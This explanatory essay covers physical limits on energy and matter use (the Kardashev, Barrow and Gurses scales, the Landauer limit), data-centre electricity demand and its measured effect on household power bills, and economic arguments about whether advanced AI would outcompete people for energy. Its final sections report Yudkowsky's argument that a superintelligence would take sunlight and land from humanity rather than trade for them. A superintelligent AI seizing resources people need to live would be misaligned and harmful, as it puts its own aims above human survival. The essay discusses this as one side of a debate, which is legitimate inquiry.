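# Physical limits on harvesting energy and matter, and whether advanced AI would compete with humans for them

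## The Kardashev scale and its extensions from energy to matter

Everything that people and machines do takes energy, and most of it also takes matter, such as fuel, metals, water and land to build on. Physics limits how much of either a civilisation can capture, but those limits are far above present use. In 2025 humanity used energy at a rate of about 1.9 × 10^13 watts (joules per second). The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 W, some twenty trillion times as much.

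Astronomers began studying these limits in the 1960s to work out what signs a distant civilisation might show. People have since used the same figures to discuss artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system that ran its own industry would draw on the sunlight, metals and land that people also need, and it might not leave them enough.

Both discussions usually measure a civilisation on the Kardashev scale, which ranks it by the power it uses, from a planet's worth to a star's to a galaxy's. The scale doesn't measure matter, information or skill, and several authors have added scales for those.

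### Conservation of energy, waste heat and radiation

Energy changes form, but no process creates or destroys it. Under this law, the conservation of energy, all the energy that enters a power station or a whole civilisation must either leave it or be stored in it. If a coal-fired station burns fuel that holds 100 joules and delivers 40 joules of electricity, the other 60 go into the nearby river and air as heat. Better engineering can convert more of the fuel's energy into electricity, but the electricity and heat together cannot exceed 100 joules.

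The 40 joules of electricity also turn into heat, but later. A kettle heats water, which then cools on the table. A lamp's light warms the walls that absorb it, and a computer chip immediately converts practically all the electricity it draws into heat. In the broad sense that matters for large civilisations, waste heat is the heat that nearly all used energy eventually becomes. Energy statistics use the term more narrowly. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the think tank Ember puts the share of global energy supply "wasted as heat" at two-thirds. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source of new energy in 2025* applies about the same share to fossil fuels alone, which lose it in combustion. Neither figure includes the heat that the useful energy becomes after it is used.

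A civilisation has to shed this heat or grow steadily hotter. Air and water can move heat around a planet, but heat crosses empty space only as radiation, which for objects near room temperature means infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate. A black surface of area A at temperature T, in kelvins above absolute zero, radiates

P = σAT^4, with σ = 5.67 × 10^-8 W per square metre per K^4.

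One square metre of surface at 300 K (27 °C) radiates about 460 W. At 600 K it radiates sixteen times as much, about 7,300 W, because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature. The surface also absorbs radiation from its surroundings, so its net loss depends on the difference between the fourth powers of the two temperatures, but the radiation from the dark sky, at 2.7 K, is negligible. A hotter radiator therefore needs less area to shed the same amount of heat.

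### What Kardashev proposed in 1964

Nikolai Kardashev was a Soviet radio astronomer and a pioneer of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). His five-page 1964 paper, "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations", mainly calculates how powerful a signal would have to be for radio astronomers of the time to detect it, according to Space.com's explainer *The Kardashev scale*.

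A civilisation that does not know where its listeners are has to broadcast in every direction. At a distance d, its power P has spread over a sphere of area 4πd^2, so a dish of area A catches only PA/(4πd^2). Because noise can hide weak signals, each bit of the message (one yes-or-no choice) must reach the dish with a minimum energy. According to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026), Kardashev set that minimum at 100 k_B T_N, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T_N is a temperature that describes the noise. Dividing the power caught by the energy per bit gives the number of bits received per second. For a given distance, dish and noise level, this rate depends only on P, and Kardashev classified civilisations by P.

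In 1964, Kardashev defined a Type I civilization as one that uses 4 × 10^12 W, his estimate of what humanity then consumed. A Type II civilization uses 4 × 10^26 W, the output of the Sun, and a Type III civilization uses 4 × 10^37 W, the output of 10^11 Suns. Ćirković (2016), a review of the scale's first fifty years, reprints the definitions, including that of Type I as a technological level "close to the level presently attained on the earth".

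The essayist Nick Nielsen argues in *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) that Kardashev's paper classed humanity as Type I, although many later writers state that humanity has not yet reached that level. In Kardashev's scheme, Type I civilisations such as our own listened for signals from Types II and III. Humanity now uses energy at nearly five times the rate Kardashev gave for Type I.

Kardashev also estimated how long it would take to reach Types II and III if power use grew by 1 per cent a year. Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, so power use doubles at equal intervals. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, or 70 years in this case. Type II requires an increase from 4 × 10^12 to 4 × 10^26 W, a factor of 10^14. That takes about 46.5 doublings, or some 3,200 years, which is Kardashev's figure. He gave 5,800 years for Type III.

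Actual growth has been faster. Global energy demand has risen sixfold in 75 years, according to the Energy Institute. That is 2.4 per cent a year, or a doubling every 29 years. If that pace held, humanity would match the Sun's output in about 1,300 years, after roughly 45 doublings. Growth may not continue at that pace (supply grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025), and using anything close to that much power on Earth would overheat the planet's surface.

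### The index K, and how Type I became a planet

In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan objected that Kardashev's types were too far apart to be useful and proposed decimal types between them. A Type 1.0 civilisation would have 10^16 W for interstellar communication, a Type 1.1 civilisation would have 10^17 W, and so on, which made humanity "something like Type 0.7". Sagan described the gap between whole-number types as a factor of about ten billion. This matches his own round numbers, but Kardashev's Types I and II differ by a factor of 10^14, and his Types II and III by a factor of 10^11.

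Sagan's book contains no equation. The SETI researcher Robert Gray went looking for its origin, and the earliest version he found was in an online encyclopaedia entry of 2004. In 2020 Gray published an updated scale with the formula

K = (log10 P − 6)/10,

where P is in watts and log10 P is the power to which one must raise ten to get P. Types I, II and III then fall at exactly 10^16, 10^26 and 10^36 W, and K = 0 at one megawatt.

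World energy supply in 2025 was 600.3 exajoules, or 6.003 × 10^20 J. Dividing by the 3.16 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives an average power of 1.9 × 10^13 W. The base-10 logarithm of that is 13.28, so humanity's Kardashev rating is (13.28 − 6)/10 = 0.73.

The Kardashev index K is logarithmic, with each tenth of a point representing a tenfold increase in power use. Type I therefore requires more than 500 times present use, although today's value of 0.73 could suggest that humanity is nearly three-quarters of the way there. At the 2025 growth rate, K rises by 0.01 in about 14 years. Gurses traces the index back to the invention of writing, counting food and animal feed as energy, and finds values of 0.40 for 3200 BCE, 0.49 for the year 1 and 0.62 for 1900. The world's data centres alone now reach 0.51, counting the fuel used to generate their electricity, which means they use more power than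 all of humanity did in the year 1.

| Type | Kardashev's value (1964) | K of that value | Modern value | Natural quantity nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 × 10^12 W | 0.66 | 10^16 W | sunlight reaching the Earth, 1.7 × 10^17 W |
| II | 4 × 10^26 W | 2.06 | 10^26 W | output of the Sun, 3.8 × 10^26 W |
| III | 4 × 10^37 W | 3.16 | 10^36 W | output of the Milky Way, about 10^37 W |

The decimal version agrees with Kardashev's estimates to within an order of magnitude only at Type II. The two differ by a factor of 40 at Type III and 2,500 at Type I, although Ćirković writes that they agree to within an order of magnitude.

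Most of the gap at Type I comes from later writers giving it meanings that are not in Kardashev's 1964 paper. Sagan never explained why he chose 10^16 W. He may have had sunlight in mind, although the Earth receives about 17 times more than that. The earliest source Gray could find that equates Type I with the sunlight falling on a planet dates from 1994. Other writers then repeated this definition and added to it. Nielsen quotes the historian George Basalla, who says humanity falls short of Type I because it cannot capture all the radiant energy that reaches the Earth, and the physicist Michio Kaku, who says Type I civilisations perhaps also control earthquakes, manipulate the weather and build cities on the ocean.

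"Type I" now has at least three values, the largest about 40,000 times the smallest. Defining it by a planet's energy is sensible, since sunlight is a natural limit for a civilisation that stays on its home planet. But "all the energy of its planet" or "of its star" is a poor unit because it varies between planets and stars. Most stars in the Milky Way are dimmer than the Sun, and a civilisation that captured all the light of a red dwarf would still fall well short of 4 × 10^26 W. Gray's formula instead sets each type at a fixed number of watts.

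### Scales for information, population and mass

Gray made similar logarithmic scales for three other quantities. The information scale replaces the watts in the formula for K with the number of bits a civilisation stores. Its zero point is a million bits, roughly one book according to *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021), an article on Centauri Dreams, a website about deep-space exploration. Sagan had already used that starting point for a lettered scale, with A for 10^6 bits, B for 10^7 and so on. He estimated that human civilisation had 10^14 or 10^15 bits in 1973. Gurses extrapolates a later census of the world's storage to about 10^23 bits, which gives an index of 1.7 on Gray's scale. Storing one bit in every atom of the Earth would give 4.4.

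Gray divides the logarithm of the population by ten, which gives 0.99 for the 7.4 billion people of 2015. The third scale applies the formula for K to the mass, in tonnes, of everything a civilisation has built. One estimate for humanity is 3 × 10^13 tonnes, the mass of a solid ball of concrete about 30 kilometres across, which gives an index of 0.75. A civilisation that turned the entire Earth into structures would reach 1.58. Gray offered no theory of how the four quantities depend on one another, and a civilisation could score high on one and low on the rest.

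Matter and power do meet in one place, which is fuel. Einstein's relation E = mc^2 assigns an energy to any mass, and every process that draws power from matter releases some fraction η of it:

P = η × (mass consumed per second) × c^2.

Conservation of energy keeps η from exceeding 1. Gurses tabulates η for a range of processes. Burning hydrogen in oxygen releases 1.8 × 10^-10 of the rest energy, fission of uranium about 0.09 per cent, and fusion of hydrogen into helium 0.7 per cent. Humanity gets most of its power by burning about 1,700 tonnes of fuel and oxygen every second. If it fused the same mass of hydrogen each second instead, K would rise by 0.76, and converting all of that mass into energy would add only about 0.2 more. To climb further, a civilisation has to gather more matter or more starlight, and some authors have considered civilisations that mine the mass of stars.

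### Barrow's scale of the small

In his book *Impossibility* (1998), the British cosmologist John Barrow reversed the Kardashev scale, classing civilisations by the smallest thing they can manipulate. He reasoned that controlling the large-scale world takes enormous energy, and people had found it took less to extend their control to smaller scales. The levels carry a minus sign to distinguish them from Kardashev's types.

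| Level | What the civilisation controls | Humanity's claim to it, by Gurses's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| I-minus | objects of its own size | building and mining, since prehistory |
| II-minus | genes | recombinant DNA, since the 1970s |
| III-minus | molecules and their bonds | stepwise synthesis of designed molecules, since about 1907 |
| IV-minus | single atoms | placement of single atoms in a laboratory, 1990 |
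| V-minus | atomic nuclei | control of the spin of single nuclei |
| VI-minus | elementary particles | control of the spin of single electrons |
| Omega-minus | space and time | none |

Ćirković, Barrow and Gurses had much the same technology in view, but their placements of humanity on this scale range from II-minus to VI-minus because they define control differently. Ćirković places it at about II-minus, with aspirations to III-minus. Barrow thought it had only just entered IV-minus, had shaky control at V-minus because of fission reactors and nuclear explosions, and had not reached VI-minus. Gurses requires that a civilisation set an object at the given level to a state it has chosen beforehand. Reactors fail this test because no one specifies what each nucleus is to do, but laboratory control of single spins qualifies for both V-minus and VI-minus.

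The philosopher Clément Vidal has combined the Kardashev and Barrow scales, giving a civilisation one coordinate for energy and another for how small a scale it can work at. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2023) reports his remark that, relative to human size, there is more to explore at small scales than at large ones. Vidal also read the Barrow scale as a trend towards efficiency, which raises the question of whether working with smaller things lowers the minimum energy a task requires. Physics can answer that question.

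### Operations per second

In September 2026, Volkan Gurses, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a scale that combines Kardashev's and Barrow's. Its unit is the control operation, which sets one two-way choice in a piece of matter to a specified value, regardless of its previous value. A logic gate that overwrites its output performs one control operation. A ribosome, the cell's machine for building proteins, performs log2 20, or about 4.3, each time it adds one of the twenty kinds of amino acid. Heating, mixing and burning do not count because they do not set anything to a specified value. Carrying an object from one known place to another does not count either.

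If a civilisation commands a power P and each operation costs an energy ε, it can perform at most

Ω = P/ε

operations per second. The present cost of switching a logic gate is about 1.5 × 10^-15 J, counting the fuel burned to make the electricity. If all of humanity's 1.9 × 10^13 W went to such gates, they would switch 1.3 × 10^28 times a second. To compare civilisations, Gurses adds to K an efficiency index

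B = (1/10) log10(ε_0/ε), with ε_0 = 2.6 × 10^-23 J,

and writes the sum as Ξ = K + B. The reference energy ε_0 is the least heat released by resetting a random bit at the temperature of the night sky. Today's gates have B = −0.78, which means that they spend nearly eight powers of ten more than that. With K = 0.73, humanity's Ξ for computing is −0.05.

A tenfold gain in efficiency thus raises the total as much as a tenfold gain in power, and in computing most of the room for improvement is in efficiency. Reaching Type I with present gates would raise Ξ by 0.27. Reducing the energy per gate operation to the physical minimum would raise it by 0.78, though the last 0.20 of this would require radiators nearly as cold as the sky. By the radiation law, a colder radiator must be larger to shed the same power. A sphere that sheds 10^26 W at 300 K needs a radius of 1.3 × 10^11 metres, slightly less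 than the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 3 K it needs 2.3 × 10^15 metres, about a quarter of a light year.

Gurses's answer about smallness rests on counting states. Suppose a switch could be in either of two positions, with no record of which, and an operation sets it to a chosen one. This lowers the switch's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, by k_B ln 2. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so entropy elsewhere must rise by at least that much. If the entropy leaves as heat at temperature T, the heat is at least k_B T ln 2 (the Landauer limit). This minimum does not depend on the switch's size, so it is the same for a lever, a gene, an atom's position or an electron's spin when two possible states are reduced to one. Cooling the device does not reduce the total energy needed, because a refrigerator must pump the heat up to the temperature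 at which the civilisation finally releases it, and the pumping takes at least as much energy as the cooling saved.

Shrinking a device can even increase the energy it uses, because confining a particle to a smaller space takes more energy under quantum mechanics. For an electron switch the width of an atom, Gurses puts this confinement energy at 6.1 × 10^-19 J, more than 20,000 times ε_0. A switch that dissipates this energy at every operation would be less efficient than a larger one. The figure depends on a choice of formula and on the assumption that the device does not recover the energy, so it is less certain than the thermal minimum.

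Miniaturisation could greatly reduce the energy computers use because early machines used far more than the physical minimum. ENIAC, an electronic computer of the 1940s, spent about 0.9 J per operation, 3 × 10^20 times the minimum at room temperature. Since 1950 the energy of one switching event has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude. Gurses attributes about five of these to shrinking and most of the rest to the change from vacuum tubes to transistors, which altered the physics of the device as well as its size. Barrow was right that smaller devices had used less energy in practice, but shrinking them did not lower the minimum, so the possible savings are limited.

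The minimum applies to operations that overwrite a random state. Reversible computing, which can run backwards, and copying a pattern into material in a known state can in principle use less energy per step. Gurses leaves reversible logic out of the count.

### Consumption and achievement

The most common criticism of the Kardashev scale is that it ranks civilisations by the power they consume, which may have little to do with what they achieve. For example, an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol car, according to Ember. If electric cars replaced all petrol cars and people drove as far as before, humanity would rank slightly lower on the scale.

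Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?* criticises people who treat the scale as a goal, including Elon Musk, who has said he wants humanity to become a Type II civilisation. The article accepts the scale as a crude guide to how a technological civilisation might grow, but argues that it is an empty goal because it leaves out society, art and people's understanding of themselves, and rewards expansion for its own sake.

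The Hungarian researcher Zoltán Galántai goes further and doubts that a civilisation's power use tracks even its expansion through space. Centauri Dreams' *The End of Super-Civilizations* (2007) describes his argument that a civilisation could settle its whole planetary system, and perhaps spread slowly to other stars, without ever reaching Type I. He would rank civilisations by the disasters they can survive, from local troubles to a nearby exploding star. Ćirković replies that nobody could observe this resilience from afar, and that surviving the larger disasters depends on spreading out and using more resources, so power would still matter to the ranking.

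In 2006 Ćirković and Robert Bradbury, who studied star-sized computers, argued from the thermodynamics of computing that Kardashev's classification should be heavily revised or abandoned. A decade later Ćirković defended it as a search tool, while admitting that it would fail in some cases, such as a population of uploaded minds living in hardware so small and efficient that its waste heat cannot be distinguished from the background. His defence is persuasive for astronomers, who can only look for what is bright, but it gives no reason to think that brighter civilisations are better or cleverer.

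The extensions partly address the complaint. Gray's scales add knowledge, people and buildings, but they still count amounts. Barrow's scale ranks skill, but it has the problem with definitions already described. Gurses's index comes closest to measuring output per unit of consumption. Humanity's Ξ for computing rose by 1.35 between ENIAC and El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers of 2025, and growth in power accounted for only 6 per cent of the rise. But Gurses concedes that a random pattern and a working machine score the same if they contain the same number of specified bits. None of these measures covers art or self-understanding.

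However, when two parties draw on the same supply, what matters is how much each consumes, and K measures that amount regardless of how efficiently it is used. If engineers made every logic gate ten times more efficient and data centre owners responded by running ten times as many, B would rise by 0.1 but the demand for electricity would not change.

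## Competition for electricity between AI data centres and households

The owners of data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems and most other online services, have responded to better efficiency in much this way. The electricity needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, yet the world's data centres used 17 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Most data centres buy power from the same grids as homes, so economists can measure what the competition costs households, but nobody can yet do the same for any larger competition between AI and people for energy.

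### How much electricity and water data centres use

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That is about 1.75 × 10^18 J, or an average of 55 GW, which is less than 7 watts per person. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts the 2024 figure at 415 TWh, about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Total electricity use grew by 3 per cent in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, so the data centres' share rose to about 1.7 per cent. Gurses puts their share of all energy use, including the fuel burned to generate the electricity, at 0.7 per cent.

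Only part of this electricity goes to AI. That part is hard to measure because an ordinary data centre may run AI models alongside email and video, but an upper limit can be calculated for the share used by AI-focused data centres. Their electricity use grew by 50 per cent in 2025, while use by data centres of all kinds grew by about 70 TWh. If the other centres did not use less electricity than in 2024, the AI-focused ones added at most 70 TWh. Since that increase was half of their 2024 use, they used at most 140 TWh in 2024 and 210 TWh in 2025, or 43 per cent of the 2025 total. Their share was lower if the other centres' use grew too.

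Simple chatbot questions account for little of the electricity AI data centres use. The IEA estimates that answering every conventional internet search with a short AI text reply would take less than 4 TWh a year. Generating video, long reasoning and running AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request, and people increasingly use AI for these tasks.

The IEA expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW and about 3 per cent of world electricity, with use at AI-focused centres tripling. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) reports that data centres already used about 4.5 per cent of US electricity in 2024 and more than 20 per cent of Virginia's, and cites a projection of 9 to 17 per cent nationally by 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects 11.8 per cent, with scenarios from 9.5 to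 15.3, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

A data centre's water use depends on how it sheds its heat. Many centres evaporate water, which carries away about 2.4 million joules per kilogram, so removing one kilowatt-hour of heat (3.6 million joules) takes about 1.5 litres. If every data centre in the world removed all its heat this way, together they would evaporate about 0.7 cubic kilometres a year. That is less than one five-thousandth of the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres that people withdraw each year from rivers, lakes and aquifers. The estimate for data centres excludes water used by the power stations that supply them.

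The amount of water can still be large for one town. A 100 MW data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would lose 3.6 million litres a day, roughly what 12,000 Americans use at home. Closed-loop systems, which recirculate the same water, can use as little as a tenth of the water, according to *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Garimella, 2026), a report on research at Rutgers University. But they need more electricity, so saving water adds to the load on the grid.

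### Local shortages

Globally, there is enough energy for data centres. China's electricity use rose by 5.1 per cent in 2025 to more than 9,500 TWh, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. That increase of about 460 TWh was nearly as much as all the world's data centres used. There is also enough sunlight. A solar farm generates roughly 10 W per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so supplying the data centres' average demand of about 55 GW would take about 5,500 square kilometres, a square 74 kilometres on each side.

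Particular places are short of power stations and wires. Builders can finish a data centre in two to three years, but a new power plant takes six to seven, according to Garimella. PJM, the grid operator and wholesale market for 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., expects 70 GW of new demand from large customers by 2038. Its region has lost 15 GW of older power plants since 2022. *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026) finds a lag in grid construction across US counties three years after the first data centres arrive.

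Some companies try to avoid the wait by generating power on site, mostly from natural gas. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of this on-site capacity may be running by 2030. But to have reliable power without the grid, a data centre has to install 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than its demand requires. Gas turbines are also scarce after orders rose 70 per cent in 2025.

Crowding many data centres into one area can also cause surpluses of power as well as shortages, which makes a grid harder to keep stable. In July 2024, a voltage fluctuation in northern Virginia caused 60 data centres to disconnect at once. According to the Belfer Center's *Project on Grid Integration*, this left the grid with 1,500 MW of surplus power, and operators had to make emergency adjustments.

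### Why a new data centre can raise or lower bills

A large new buyer pushes the price up in most markets but may not do so for electricity, because much of a household's bill pays for power plants and wires that cost the same however much electricity customers use.

If a grid has $100 million a year in fixed costs and sells one million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, each with $40 in fuel and other running costs, it must charge an average of $140 per MWh to cover its costs. If a data centre then buys another 200,000 MWh a year and the existing plants and wires can supply it, the fixed costs are spread over more sales and the average price falls to about $123. But if the grid has to spend an extra $50 million a year on new equipment, and average running costs rise to $50 per MWh because operators turn to more expensive plants, the average price rises to $175. New demand lowers the average price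 when the extra cost of serving it, per MWh, is below the old average price.

Watten and colleagues, writing for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which power companies fund, think new demand has usually met this condition in the United States. They add that new plants often cost less per unit of electricity than older ones.

Even when the average electricity price rises, households don't necessarily pay for the increase, because regulators decide how to divide costs among customers. But utilities have reasons to favour data centres. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) describes how utilities competing for big technology companies can offer them discounts and recover the money from other customers.

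### Measured effects on household bills

Comparing electricity prices in places with and without data centres is misleading, because companies choose places where power is cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore looked for something that attracts data centres but has no other connection to today's electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state, because telecom companies later laid fibre-optic cable along the highways and data centres need fast connections. After controlling for population and economic output, they found that a 10 per cent increase in a state's data centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by about 0.4 per cent. Between 2019 and 2024 the average customer's state increased its capacity by 160 per cent, which implies a fall in prices of about 6 per cent.

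The highway plan only weakly predicts where data centres are located, but a test designed for weak predictors ruled out a price increase. The result still depends on highways affecting power prices only through data centres and not, for example, by attracting factories.

Other researchers found small increases. A working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described by EconoTimes, used utility data from 2010 to 2024 and estimated a 2.1 per cent increase in household prices. The average effect across all customers was 5.6 per cent at investor-owned utilities and zero at customer-owned cooperatives.

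Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied 385 data centres and electricity prices at 42 utilities. They attributed $1.70 per megawatt-hour (MWh) of household prices to data centres added between 2020 and 2025 (Nordqvist 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). A home that uses 1 MWh a month would pay $1.70 more each month. For industrial customers, the increase was $5.40 per MWh. The increases were associated with colocation centres, which rent space to other businesses. The team found no discernible rise from the big technology companies' own sites.

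| Research | Area and period | How the researchers estimated it | Household price or bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | US states, 2015–2024 | 1947 highway plan used to predict data centre locations | about 6% lower, 2019–2024 |
| MIT, via EconoTimes | US utilities, 2010–2024 | price changes linked to data centres' arrival | 2.1% higher |
| Rana, Kaps and Netessine, via Nordqvist | 42 US utilities, 2020–2025 | estimate of prices without the new centres | $1.70 per MWh higher |
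| Garimella | 22,834 ZIP codes in 24 states, 2014–2024 | household spending compared across areas | $2.09 a month higher, or no effect with more controls |
| PJM's market monitor, via Garimella | New Jersey, from June 2025 | data centres' share of a rise in the regional capacity price | roughly 11–13% higher |

The last row is much larger than the others because it measures a different effect. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand is highest. The auction price for 2025–26 was $269.92 per megawatt per day, up from $28.92. This increase adds about $22 a month for a household that needs 3 kW at peak, and it raised New Jersey bills by 17 to 20 per cent. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63 per cent of the increase in the auction price to data centres. Multiplying the two percentages gives the 11 to 13 per cent in the table.

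New Jersey has only 50 of the 2,277 data centres in Garimella's data, while Virginia, which buys electricity in the same market, has 552. Comparing ZIP codes with and without a data centre cannot detect an effect that raises bills in both. Comparing states has a similar weakness, because Watten and colleagues' method removes any price change that all states share.

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) simulates how operators dispatch power plants hour by hour in 23 connected US regions. It estimates that by 2025 data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by 6.9 per cent nationally and 15 per cent in northern Virginia. It projects that the national effect will reach 12.3 per cent by 2028. Wholesale electricity is only part of a household's bill, so the percentage effect on bills is smaller.

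Households also pay for new transmission lines. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied four large US grids and put the infrastructure costs of data centre growth at $8.25 billion in 2025. Data centres paid 38 per cent and residents paid most of the rest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) adds that poorer rural households paid a disproportionate share.

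The evidence up to 2024 therefore suggests that data centres had a small local effect on electricity prices, which may have been upward or downward. The evidence from 2025 suggests that they raised prices substantially where a regional market ran short of capacity. Bills have also risen for many other reasons. California's prices rose by nearly 40 per cent, largely because of wildfire costs, while its data centres grew only modestly. A Columbia University literature review, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, concludes that average US prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 and rose faster than inflation in 2025, for reasons that varied by region.

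The older results may not hold for much longer. In their summary for EPRI, Watten and colleagues warn that shortages of turbines and transformers could make new capacity cost more than the supply it replaces, and that AI data centres may be too large and arrive too quickly for the price-lowering effect to continue. Garimella found a lag of four to five years before a new data centre affects local bills, so data ending in 2024 would miss much of the AI boom's effect. However, in *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation*, Kay, Kilian and Taylor (2026) expect data centres to add only 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to US inflation in 2030.

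Governments and companies have begun to shift more of the cost of supplying data centres onto their operators. According to the World Resources Institute, the utility AEP Ohio now charges data centres for at least 85 per cent of the energy they sign up for, even if they use less. This protects other customers if a centre turns out smaller than planned. In March 2026, large technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the energy infrastructure their new data centres need, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*.

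### Comparative advantage

Households that lose their income cannot outbid data centres for long, so their access to electricity depends partly on wages. If AI systems become better than people at every job, it is unclear whether people will still earn enough to buy energy and food.

People often cite the theory of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817, as reassurance about competition with advanced AI. The theory shows that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects superintelligence to be disastrous for humanity, accepts the theory but disputes the reassurance. He illustrates the theory with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024).

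| | Time to make 10 hot dogs | Time to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours, and if Sylvania makes only hot dogs, it can make 45 in 45 hours. Freedonia then trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, and both countries have what they wanted for less work.

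This works because the two countries give up different amounts of one product to make the other. Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, because it could have spent that time making buns. Sylvania is slower at making both products, but it gives up only 1.5 buns per hot dog. Both countries are therefore better off if Sylvania sells hot dogs to Freedonia at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns each.

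According to the theory, trade always brings a gain over not trading, but the gain may be too small to live on. If Sylvania's people had only 40 working hours available, they would fall short of 30 hot dogs and 30 buns even with trade.

### Scarce chips and the price of human work

In March 2024 the economics writer Noah Smith used comparative advantage to argue that people could keep plentiful, well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at everything. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making investments. Smith reasoned that as long as computing power is limited, using a chip for one job likewise means giving up another, so its owners will use it where it earns most. People can do the remaining work, which could pay very well in a very rich economy.

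A simple calculation shows what his argument requires. Suppose an AI system can do a person's daily work using e kilowatt-hours of electricity, at a price of p per kWh, and hardware that rents for h. An employer who cares only about the work will pay the person no more than the machine would cost:

highest wage = ep + h.

If the person needs n kilowatt-hours a day to live, including the energy used to produce food, that energy costs np. The wage can cover this only if h is at least (n − e)p. High pay therefore depends on expensive hardware, and hardware stays expensive only while chips are scarce relative to demand.

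This example assumes that the machine uses 2 kWh and the person needs 20 kWh, about a third of the average person's current energy use. American households paid about $0.18 per kWh in July 2026. The other prices in the table are invented.

| Situation | Price per kWh | Hardware rent for a day's work | Highest daily wage | Cost of 20 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips, cheap energy | $0.18 | $100 | $100.36 | $3.60 |
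| Plentiful chips, cheap energy | $0.18 | $1 | $1.36 | $3.60 |
| Plentiful chips, scarce energy | $5 | $1 | $11 | $100 |

The top row is Smith's case. In the bottom row, AI firms can earn $5 from one more kilowatt-hour and nobody can build more power plants, so the firms bid the price up to $5. A household that can spend $60 a day on energy can offer at most $3 for each of the 20 kWh it needs, so the firms outbid it. Its members can still gain from trade, since an $11 wage buys 2.2 kWh, but they cannot live on that.

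Rich buyers do not price households out of electricity if supply can grow. If new plants could deliver electricity for $0.10 per kWh, investors would keep building them as long as the price was well above that. Even if AI firms bought enormous amounts, households would still pay close to $0.10, plus the cost of the wires. A local shortage would therefore raise prices only until supply caught up, but a permanent physical limit could keep them high. Smith recognised competition for energy as a weak point of his argument, and suggested that governments could restrict how much energy went to AI.

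The wage ceiling also has exceptions, because some customers will pay extra for a human musician, priest or nurse and would not accept a machine at any price. Any estimate of how many people such work could support is a guess.

### The horse analogy and Yudkowsky's objection

Horses are the usual example of workers whom comparative advantage did not protect. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses were as strong as before cars, lorries and tractors arrived, and there was still work they could have done, but for most of them that work was no longer worth the feed and the land needed to grow it. Owners sold them for slaughter or stopped breeding them.

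Yudkowsky objects that the trade argument relies on Ricardo's arithmetic, which assumes that everyone's labour goes on existing. His 2024 essay answers people who think a superintelligence would leave humanity alone because the solar system is so large. Some of them hope that people could pay for the sunlight they need. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from the billionaire Bernard Arnault by selling him a biscuit. Arnault would have to want the biscuit, value it at more than $77 and be unable to get one more cheaply elsewhere. The last condition is the same limit as the wage ceiling, since a superintelligence could presumably make anything people offered it for less than the sunlight was worth.

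He also points out that trading with someone can be less profitable than taking their land. European settlers could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them on their land, but Ricardo's theory does not imply that this would have made the settlers richer.

Yudkowsky is right that the theory does not cover whether wages stay above subsistence. But his argument does not establish that they will fall below it, because that depends on the price of chips and energy, and on how much people will pay for human company. Smith and Yudkowsky mostly disagree about how long chips will stay scarce. People can build more chip factories, and a superintelligence might build them far faster, so chip scarcity seems to me a weak protection in the long run.

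### Property, taxes and reserved supplies

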